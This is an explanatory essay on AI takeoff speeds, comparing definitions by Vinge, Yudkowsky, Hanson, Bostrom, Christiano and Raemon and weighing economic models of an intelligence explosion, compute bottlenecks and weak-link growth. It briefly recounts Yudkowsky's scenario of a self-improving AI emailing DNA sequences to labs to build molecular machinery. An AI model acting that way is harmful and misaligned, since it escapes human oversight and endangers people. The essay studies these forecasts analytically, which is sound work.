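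Christiano opens *Takeoff speeds* by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. The contrast involves both concentration and continuity, but his test measures only world output. A continuous takeoff shared by many companies could fail the test if AI had little effect on the economy until late.

### The trouble with "slow"

"Slow takeoff" refers to how smoothly AI advances, but many people take it to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, misread it this way for years and objected to the term in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). The two ideas were easy to confuse because Christiano happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a longer wait for AGI.

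Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff may well reach superintelligence sooner than a sharp one, because each generation of AI is useful enough to help build the next, which speeds up research early on. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end, so people have to do most of the work at their own pace.

Suppose in one world AI helps researchers from the start. Human-level AI arrives in six years, and far superhuman AI follows three years later. In another world AI helps researchers little until it reaches human level. That takes twelve years, but far superhuman AI then follows in three weeks. Most people would call the first world's three-year takeoff the slow one, although far superhuman AI arrives three years earlier there.

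The word "slow" can also be misleading, because a slow takeoff might still move quickly once it is under way. One commenter on Raemon's post recalled Christiano describing his slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution but a hundred times faster. If the industrial revolution lasted 150 years, that would be 18 months. Another commenter thought Christiano meant something more like five to ten years. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, captions a graph of the two takeoffs in its textbook with a note that the "slow" one is "by no means" slow. It also covers speed and continuity as separate subjects in the textbook.

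Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or else with "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history. Raemon would also accept "continuous" and "discontinuous" but doubts that people will keep using words with so many syllables. The commenters raised several difficulties:

- "Smooth" sounds reassuring, even though a smooth takeoff might overwhelm people.
- A smooth takeoff can also be short. One commenter imagined that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10³³ computing operations, and that superintelligence needs 10³⁴. Developers who steadily increased their computing power might cover that gap in about a year.
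- "Long" and "short" takeoff describe duration directly, but they are easy to mix up with long and short timelines.
- "Concentrated" and "distributed" might lead to better arguments, because much of the worry about a fast takeoff is that one company or country could end up with most of the power.

Another commenter rejected pairs of words altogether, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. This commenter prefers to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them. One such interval runs from when senior officials realise what is coming to when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together. Governments would have to take any drastic action within that time. This is the most informative of the suggestions, because anyone can see what the forecast is about and later check whether it was right. But writers will still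 need a short name for each picture, and a number doesn't show who controls the AI or how much notice people get.

### Four test cases

Four imaginary takeoffs show where the definitions part ways.

In one scenario, an AI system in a single laboratory goes from human level to far superhuman in four days, and nobody outside the laboratory expects it. World output then doubles within a year.

(b) The same improvement takes 18 months and many small steps, again inside one laboratory. The company at first keeps the system to itself, so world output continues to grow at about 3% a year. Once the company puts the system to work, world output doubles within a year.

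(c) Many companies bring AI from human level to far superhuman over about five years. World output doubles over the first four years and doubles again in the fifth.

(d) AI ability rises steadily for thirty years, from human level to far superhuman, and world output keeps growing at 3% a year.

| Definition | (a) Four days, one laboratory | (b) 18 months, one laboratory | (c) Output doubles in four years, then in one | (d) Thirty years of steady growth |
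|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Hard | Unclear | Soft | Soft |
| Yudkowsky: fast and local | Hard | Hard, but at the slow end | Not hard | Not hard |
| Hanson: does the whole economy speed up together? | No | No | Yes, but less than he expected | No |
| LessWrong | Hard | Unclear | Soft | Soft |
| Bostrom | Fast | Moderate | Moderate | Slow |
| Christiano | Fast | Fast | Slow | No takeoff |
| Raemon | Sharp | Smooth inside the laboratory, sharp outside | Smooth | Smooth |

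The four-day takeoff is easy to classify because it is short, sudden, secret and confined to one project. The authors classify the 18-month takeoff differently because it has only some of these features. It lasts more than 13,000 hours, far longer than Vinge's 100 hours, but outsiders see no precursors. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration and would call it moderate. By Christiano's test it is fast, because output doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years. It also falls within the two years that Yudkowsky allows. But if other people found out about the system after twelve months, they would have six months to respond, a possibility Hanson raised.

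World output can also show little sign of a coming takeoff even when nobody is hiding AI progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI grows faster than everything else but starts out too small to have much effect on total output. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and doubles its production every six months, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. After four and a half years, total output is only about 70% higher than at the start. It then doubles in roughly the next twelve months. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI production grew at the same rate throughout. Anyone who wanted to see it coming would have to watch AI itself rather than the whole economy.

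In the thirty-year case, output never doubles in four years, so the case does not meet Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff. Since he defines "fast" as the opposite of "slow", a literal reading would make thirty years of ordinary growth a fast takeoff. Barnett avoids this by adding a third category, "no takeoff", for a world in which output never doubles within a single year. That label fits the economy in this example but not the AI, which still becomes far superhuman.

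Vinge's definition counts both the five-year and the thirty-year takeoff as soft, but living through them could be very different. In the five-year case, output quadruples in five years, while in the thirty-year case it grows by a factor of about 2.4 over thirty years. The five-year takeoff might overwhelm a government that could keep up with the thirty-year one.

From here on, a *soft takeoff* is one that lasts years or longer and that people can see happening. Christiano's "slow takeoff" is soft, and *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, also uses "soft takeoff" for his view. A *hard takeoff* is abrupt, with little warning, and often happens within one project. It lasts from hours to months, depending on the author. The 18-month takeoff inside a closed laboratory is slow for a hard takeoff, but it counts as one because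 almost nobody could see it until it was over.

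## The argument for a hard takeoff

A hard takeoff could begin with a single lucky discovery, but most people who expect one think it will come from AI doing AI research. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI can take over the work of AI research.
2. Better AI makes that research go faster.
3. The gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as chips for experiments, holds it back.

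If all four are true, each round of improvement comes sooner than the last and AI ability climbs abruptly. The argument is mainly about software, because a takeoff that had to wait for a new chip factory would take years, not months. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore assumes that an AI can make large gains with computing power it already has or can quickly rent.

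In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, an AI begins a string of self-improvements that doesn't level off. By the time the easy ones run out, it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular machinery. He thought reaching superintelligence might take anything from seconds to years. The protein-folding detail has dated badly, because a specialised program, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 and no takeoff followed.

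### Handing the research over

AI can speed up AI research without taking over all of it at once, but the share left to people limits the speedup. Suppose AI did 90% of the work instantly and all the human researchers moved to the remaining 10%. If every part of the work were essential, research could go at most ten times faster. If AI did 99%, the limit would be a hundred times, so the human share has to keep shrinking for progress to keep accelerating.

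Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model that separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Standard models combine the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

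In his model, a software-driven explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that people still have to do hold back progress. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, it can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be divided among them, so there are no more AI researchers than before.

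Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli instead uses the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR found that the task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to some length and none beyond it, and that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. Each doubling would let AI do about 60% of the work still left to people. By this estimate, capability is improving more than three times as fast as an explosion requires.

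The argument is weakest in assuming that research tasks are hard for AI because they are long. Choosing which experiment deserves a month of computing time may take an experienced researcher only ten minutes, yet it could be the last thing AI learns to do well.

### Whether more researchers means faster research

Once AI can do research, its developer can make copies of it. If someone halves the computing power needed to run each copy, the same chips can run twice as many. AI has already contributed small efficiency gains. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.

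But doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of progress. Two teams may make the same discovery, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky himself thinks human science scales "ludicrously poorly". He sees no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists grew enormously. If this is because discoveries have to come one after another, a million AI researchers might do little better than a thousand.

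Yudkowsky suspects that the reasons are mostly human limitations. Scientists exchange ideas through slow speech and writing, spend years in training and may defend old theories until they retire. AI researchers could copy what one had learned directly into the others. As evidence that people combine their thinking badly, he cites a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against a large crowd. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's forum during the game, which weakens the example considerably. He also says that the sociology of science is not really his field. So it is fairly safe to say that more AI researchers would speed up research, but much harder to say by how much.

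### Bostrom's ratio

Even very fast research will not cause a takeoff if improvements become harder to find at the same rate. Bostrom expresses this as a ratio, which the philosopher David Thorstad sets out and criticises. As Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives it:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving AI. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the AI's intelligence by one unit. If AI does all the design work and recalcitrance stays constant, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves by twice as many units a month, which is ordinary exponential growth.

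Bostrom gets an explosion by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. An AI that is twice as intelligent then puts twice the effort into a problem half as hard, and gains four times as many units of intelligence a month. In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom bases his claim that the problem gets easier on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. With software advances added, he supposes that the capacity of AI systems doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance is falling. Thorstad replies that history supports neither the doubling of capacity nor the constant effort. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but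 it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Effort also grew, since keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

Bostrom also describes ways progress might be easy at the critical time. Developers might give an AI the whole Library of Congress to read, run it on more hardware, or find the one software insight it was missing. Thorstad accepts that more reading and better hardware would help, but sees no reason to expect the gains to continue all the way to superintelligence. He thinks the appeal to a missing insight restates the hope that an explosion will happen. He is right that these examples do not establish low recalcitrance. The ratio is a clear way to pose the question, but answering it requires evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve.

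### The step from apes to humans

Yudkowsky looks for that evidence in evolution. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, human evolution should have slowed down as our ancestors became smarter. He sees no sign that it did. In his rough chronology, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the next step, to *Homo sapiens*, took 1.8 million.

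The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, has much the same layout, and uses about 20% of the body's energy. As the brain evolved to work more efficiently, it could have shrunk and done the same thinking with less energy, but it grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better "algorithms" in the brain made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

He adds that evolution is slow and can't plan ahead. A gene that gives a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. If evolution could still get from apes to people without getting stuck, engineers who can plan should be able to make similar progress.

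One difficulty is that natural selection may have increasingly favoured intelligence over other traits, such as strong teeth, as our ancestors competed more by outwitting each other. Intelligence could then have improved steadily even if further improvements were getting harder. Yudkowsky accepts that this selection probably did increase. But he points out that mutations with very small benefits usually die out, so the benefit of each new mutation can't have shrunk very far.

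People may instead owe their lead to language. Chimpanzees can't pass on what they learn nearly as well, and they never built up the knowledge needed to reach the Moon. If language was a threshold our ancestors crossed once, AI can't gain as much by crossing it again. Yudkowsky suggests that people may be barely over the threshold, since they can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another but AIs could. But he acknowledges that going from no sharing to a little may bring most of the benefit.

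Christiano also replies in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not technology, so their lack of technology is little evidence of how hard it would have been to make a slightly better technologist. When our ancestors began to live in a way that rewarded tools and teaching, evolution started to select for those abilities, and they rose quickly from a low base. AI developers, by contrast, try to make useful systems at every stage, so they should see usefulness rise more steadily.

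Christiano's reply is a good reason not to expect a sudden jump in usefulness like the one between chimpanzees and people. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve on the way to the human level. The fossil record can't show whether it becomes steeply harder above that level, because it contains no species more intelligent than us. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty rose sharply at that point, especially as most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

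### The feedback model

Yudkowsky introduces feedback with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow because a few of the neutrons came from delayed decays. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how much each round multiplies the neutrons and how long each round takes.

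The usual measure of the returns to each round of AI research is *r*, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per day.

Suppose cumulative research has doubled. The software is now 2^r times as good, so research goes 2^r times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, so it takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long. The percentage growth rate of cumulative research is therefore proportional to its size raised to the power r − 1.

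The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of research | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months | 6 months |
| Third | 15.8 months | 12 months | 9.1 months | 3 months |
| Tenth | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months | 17 hours |
| All doublings added together | No limit | No limit | About 93 months | 24 months |
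| Improvement in software per doubling | 1.7 times | 2 times | 2.3 times | 4 times |

With r = 0.8, the first ten doublings take about 20 years. With r = 2, the doublings come faster and faster and all happen before month 24, as in the fastest case in the background section. That pattern could not last, because the tenth doubling would have to take 17 hours, which is too short for many experiments, and because there is a limit to how good software can become on a fixed set of chips.

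An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but the takeoff may still be soft. With r = 1.2, the time between doublings approaches zero only after about 93 months. The first ten doublings take almost six years, by which time the software is about 4,000 times as good, so people would have years to see the improvement happening.

How long a takeoff would last depends as much on the length of the first doubling as on r. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, the whole series for r = 1.2 would fit into less than eight months, which would be a hard takeoff.

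### What the estimates of r look like

Researchers usually estimate r by measuring how fast software in one field became more efficient and dividing that by how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli compares his estimate with several others. Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used image recognition and language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025) also used image recognition in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave only a range, based on several fields.

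| Estimate by | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

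Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they imply very different speeds of progress. In the simple model, with a first doubling of 12 months, progress keeps slowing down at the chess figure of 0.83. At Tadepalli's 1.07, the doublings speed up so that infinitely many occur within about 21 years. At the 1.89 from language models, they occur within about 26 months. The published estimates are therefore compatible with a fizzle, a soft takeoff and something close to a hard one.

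Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range he judged plausible. In 49% of them, both capability and efficiency improved fast enough for an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only what researchers have published so far. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion never occurred when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, but did 85% of the time when it was in its fastest fifth.

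The rate of efficiency progress is the number researchers know least about. One estimate Tadepalli uses has the cost of a fixed level of performance falling more than threefold each year, after allowing for better hardware. Another, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, puts progress at only about 9% a year, excluding improvements whose benefit depends on scale, which made up most of the gains between 2012 and 2023. If much of the past progress came from methods that help only in ever larger training runs, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not expect it to continue at the same rate.

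### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

Thorstad doubts that any such growth would last. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad argues that fast growth over some period is weak evidence for fast growth over many more doublings. He thinks an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

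Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued for an intelligence explosion partly by pointing out how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when there were still many easy discoveries to make.

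The best answer to the fishing argument is that r already includes the growing difficulty of research. Research can keep getting harder and still speed up if the number of researchers grows fast enough. In Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5. There was no explosion because better chips did not produce more human researchers. If AI does the research, better software increases the number of researchers.

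Thorstad makes another argument, which this answer does not address. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If the same is true of intelligence, a 33-million-fold improvement in chips or software may produce a fairly modest improvement in thinking.

How fast progress appears depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and such a rise took Go programs past the best professionals in about a year. In weather forecasting, by contrast, steady gains in accuracy require ever more computing. Nobody knows whether AI research is more like these games or more like weather forecasting.

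People who expect a hard takeoff can also argue that it requires only more AI researchers, not more intelligent ones. But a large number of mediocre researchers may never have the ideas that one very good researcher would, as in the example of the students and Alec Radford.

So Thorstad has not shown that r is below 1, and his evidence on chips suggests that it is above 1. His claim that nobody has shown that r would *stay* above 1 is stronger. The estimates come from limited periods in a few fields, and a long explosion would have to continue far beyond the range of those data. A hard takeoff might not require such a long explosion, since a shorter one could still produce an AI far more capable than people.

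### Whether chips hold research back

Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. There may be several outside the laboratory, but the most important one for a software-driven takeoff is the laboratory's own supply of chips for experiments. The argument that this supply would slow a takeoff is called the *compute objection*.

How serious it is depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*. If laboratories use 2% more compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, labour and compute are *substitutes*, so a laboratory with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. Below 1, they are *complements*, and a shortage of one limits how much more of the other can help, just as a restaurant with one oven eventually gains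 little from hiring more cooks.

With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of 0.5, effective research effort is 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute). If both start at 1 and compute stays fixed, ten times as much labour raises effort to 1.82, a hundred times as much to 1.98, and an unlimited amount to 2. Billions of AI researchers would therefore only double the pace of research. The next table repeats this calculation for other elasticities.

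| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

The objection is strongest at low elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.8, labour and compute are still complements, but research could in principle go sixteen times faster, which would fit a year's work into about three weeks. That would be a large burst of progress, even though research could not keep accelerating.

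Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions for an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, r has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

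Whitfill and Wu then try to measure the elasticity from what four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) spent between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years, and the developers bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs. One would expect this if compute can replace labour. The resulting estimate of the elasticity is 2.58.

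Their other model assumes that an experiment has to be reasonably close in size to the best current models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The relevant input is therefore the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford. Frontier models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the share of spending on wages still fell. Developers kept buying experiments as their relative price rose, which suggests that labour could not easily replace them. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

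The same 27 observations thus support either no limit or a complete block, depending on the model. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. They have better data for the first, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the result, which should not have happened if that model were right.

The data on research compute, which matter most, are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

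A more basic problem is that nearly all of these data come from a time when people did the research and the numbers of researchers and chips grew together. They provide little evidence about a laboratory whose supply of researchers grows a thousandfold while its number of chips stays the same.

More efficient software would not automatically get around the problem. It reduces the compute needed for a given experiment, but it also makes the best models more powerful, so experiments have to become more ambitious to keep up. AI systems doing the research would have to learn more from each experiment. If they could predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, they could run a thousand tests with the compute for one full-sized experiment. Human researchers already do this to some extent. Whether AI could become much better at it than people is probably the most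 important open question about the compute objection, and it can't be answered using either of Whitfill and Wu's models.

Tadepalli's paper does not settle the matter either, because his model includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments. His 49% is therefore the share of simulations in which AI could supply enough research labour for an explosion. If experiments are a severe bottleneck, an explosion might not happen even in those cases.

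### How far an explosion would go

Davidson and Houlden's forecast, published by the research organisation Forethought, begins when AI can fully automate AI research. They think it about 60% likely that software improvements would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% likely that they would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means the progress made in a year at the recent rate, including gains from more and better chips.

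Three years of progress in one would be a marked acceleration, but not obviously a leap from human level to far superhuman ability. Ten years in one would be much closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. So even forecasters who take a software explosion seriously and assume full automation do not consider the most extreme version the most likely.

Their result depends partly on how much AI software can improve before it reaches its limits. To estimate this, they asked various people how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had reviewers check the answers. One of the two authors, replying to readers on LessWrong, called these estimates especially speculative. He agreed that the range should be much wider, with more weight on "really dramatic intelligence explosions". A wider range would also include more cases in which software is already fairly close to its limits, so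 that an explosion would end before it had gone very far.

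## The argument for a soft takeoff

Most people who expect a soft takeoff accept that AI will speed up AI research, and Hanson and Christiano even expect the economy to grow many times faster than it does today. But proponents of a soft takeoff doubt that the change will come abruptly or within a single project. Their case has four main parts: technology usually improves in small steps, progress comes from many people and firms, tasks that machines can't do hold back all the others, and experiments and institutions take time.

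### Worse versions usually come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone usually builds the worse version first. An AI that does most AI research, but slowly or with many mistakes, should therefore come before one that does all of it well. Christiano thinks the worse version would already transform the world, making growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as an incredibly intelligent AI would. Whoever built the better version would then gain only a small lead over rivals whose AI was nearly as good.

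In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects weaker AI to have changed the world radically by then, and thinks his opponents expect it to be much less useful for some reason. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to the pattern he expects, and the step from chimpanzees to humans as the best argument against it. He revised his view of takeoff in 2026, but the historical claim can be checked separately from that view.

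AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tests this directly. It examines 38 trends in 21 case studies, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs, and measures each jump by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress.

| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
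| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| At least 100 years, and a clear break from the earlier trend | 14 | 12 of 38 |

The researchers treat twelve trends out of 38 as a loose upper bound, because they chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps. On average, large and clear breaks made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend and 14% of its total progress. Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, although the researchers had only two earlier years to compare AlexNet's result with.

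Just ten events produced the 14 large, clear breaks, and nuclear weapons were the most extreme. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

The causes of the jumps matter more for AI than their number. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress in aircraft produced a sudden jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of the time. Planes then got faster every few years, but none could fly the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when one made the crossing about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

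Airplanes improved for years before one could cross an ocean, and AI research may have a similar threshold. If AI systems get steadily better at research but still need a person to get them unstuck every few days, a laboratory can run only as many as its staff can supervise. Once the systems stopped getting stuck, it could run as many as its chips allowed, and research might suddenly go much faster even though the systems had improved gradually.

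But people could see planes improving for sixteen years before 1919. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile, which people could have predicted by noticing that rockets were gaining speed faster than planes. So even where the continuity argument doesn't rule out a jump, it gives some reason to expect warning.

The argument for a soft takeoff is less informative about how long a takeoff would last. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a steady exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was a jump of about 400 years. But the warships' growth rate had itself been rising, and compared with that trend, the jump was only 11 or 13 years. If AI doubling times keep shrinking, a very fast takeoff may likewise stay on trend.

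*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay, discusses Tom Davidson's forecast of gradual but rapid progress. In his forecast, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and clearly superhuman AI follows within another year. That is a soft takeoff by the definition used here, though four years is not long to prepare.

People who expect a hard takeoff also ask what would keep progress smooth. *Foom and Doom 1* argues that a smooth takeoff needs a slow-to-remove bottleneck that lets AI become impressive but keeps it below superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Its author can't see what that bottleneck would be. This is a fair challenge, and the other arguments for a soft takeoff are mostly attempts to meet it.

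### Many small contributions

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements, made by different people and firms that copy and trade with one another, and that there is no single ingredient to find. A firm with a better method pulls ahead for a while, until its rivals learn it. To outgrow the rest of the world, one project would have to make more of these improvements than everyone else combined.

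Reducing Suffering's *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends* extends this to intelligence. Nuclear weapons and aircraft depended on insights into fairly simple physics, whereas intelligence, like an economy, seems to depend on many parts that interact in complex ways. The essay gives the example of an economy that is the sum of 100 equally important components. If one of them grew tenfold overnight, the economy would grow by only 9%.

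In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that making something valuable in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors takes many separate advances. He argued that the more people have already searched a field, the less likely a small idea is to have a big effect without much more work. If he is right, AI was more likely to produce a surprise when few people worked on it than it is now.

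Hanson also has a historical argument, but it gives some support to both pictures. He divides human history into eras of fairly steady growth. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up more than sixtyfold again. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, not far from Hanson's guess of a week to a month.

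The transitions to farming and industry support a soft takeoff in that no single farm or factory took over the world in either. Britain industrialised first, and its neighbours were copying it within decades. But both transitions were enormous departures from the previous trend, so they give little support to the expectation that growth will carry on as before. The change to industrial growth took perhaps two centuries, or about a fifth of the time the economy took to double in the farming era. The economy now doubles every 15 years, and a fifth of that would be three years. That is at the short end of a soft takeoff, and two past transitions, one of them prehistoric, are very weak evidence for it.

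The best reply to Hanson is that a single laboratory with enough chips could run thousands of AI researchers and make the many small improvements itself. Whether its rivals kept up would depend on how fast it was progressing. Suppose they were always six months behind. The leader would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals if AI ability doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. So copying keeps projects close in ability only while progress is fairly slow, and Hanson partly assumes the soft takeoff he is arguing for.

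### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) treat all tasks as complements, so a shortage of any one limits the whole. The tasks in shortest supply are the *weak links*. In this model, a single component that kept growing can't dominate the total, as it eventually would in an economy that was a simple sum of its parts.

Suppose a product takes ten equally costly tasks to make, and the elasticity of substitution among them is 0.5. Machines then become infinitely good at some of the tasks, while nothing else changes.

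- With five tasks automated, output doubles.
- With nine automated, it rises tenfold.
- With all ten automated, there is no limit.

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating the first five raises output less than automating the ninth, which takes output from five times its original level to ten times.

The general formula is:

*new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

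Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution among tasks. The next table applies the formula to several cases.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of output | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third of output | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of output | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

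Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work makes up half of everything people are paid for, and they use the one-third case to represent it. They take σ to be 0.3, so even AI that was infinitely good at all of that work would raise output by less than a fifth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones draws a comparison with desktop computers. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

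Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. New ideas make machines better, which leads to more automation and more ideas. In one version, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the average task. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been if growth had stayed constant.

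In the other version, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

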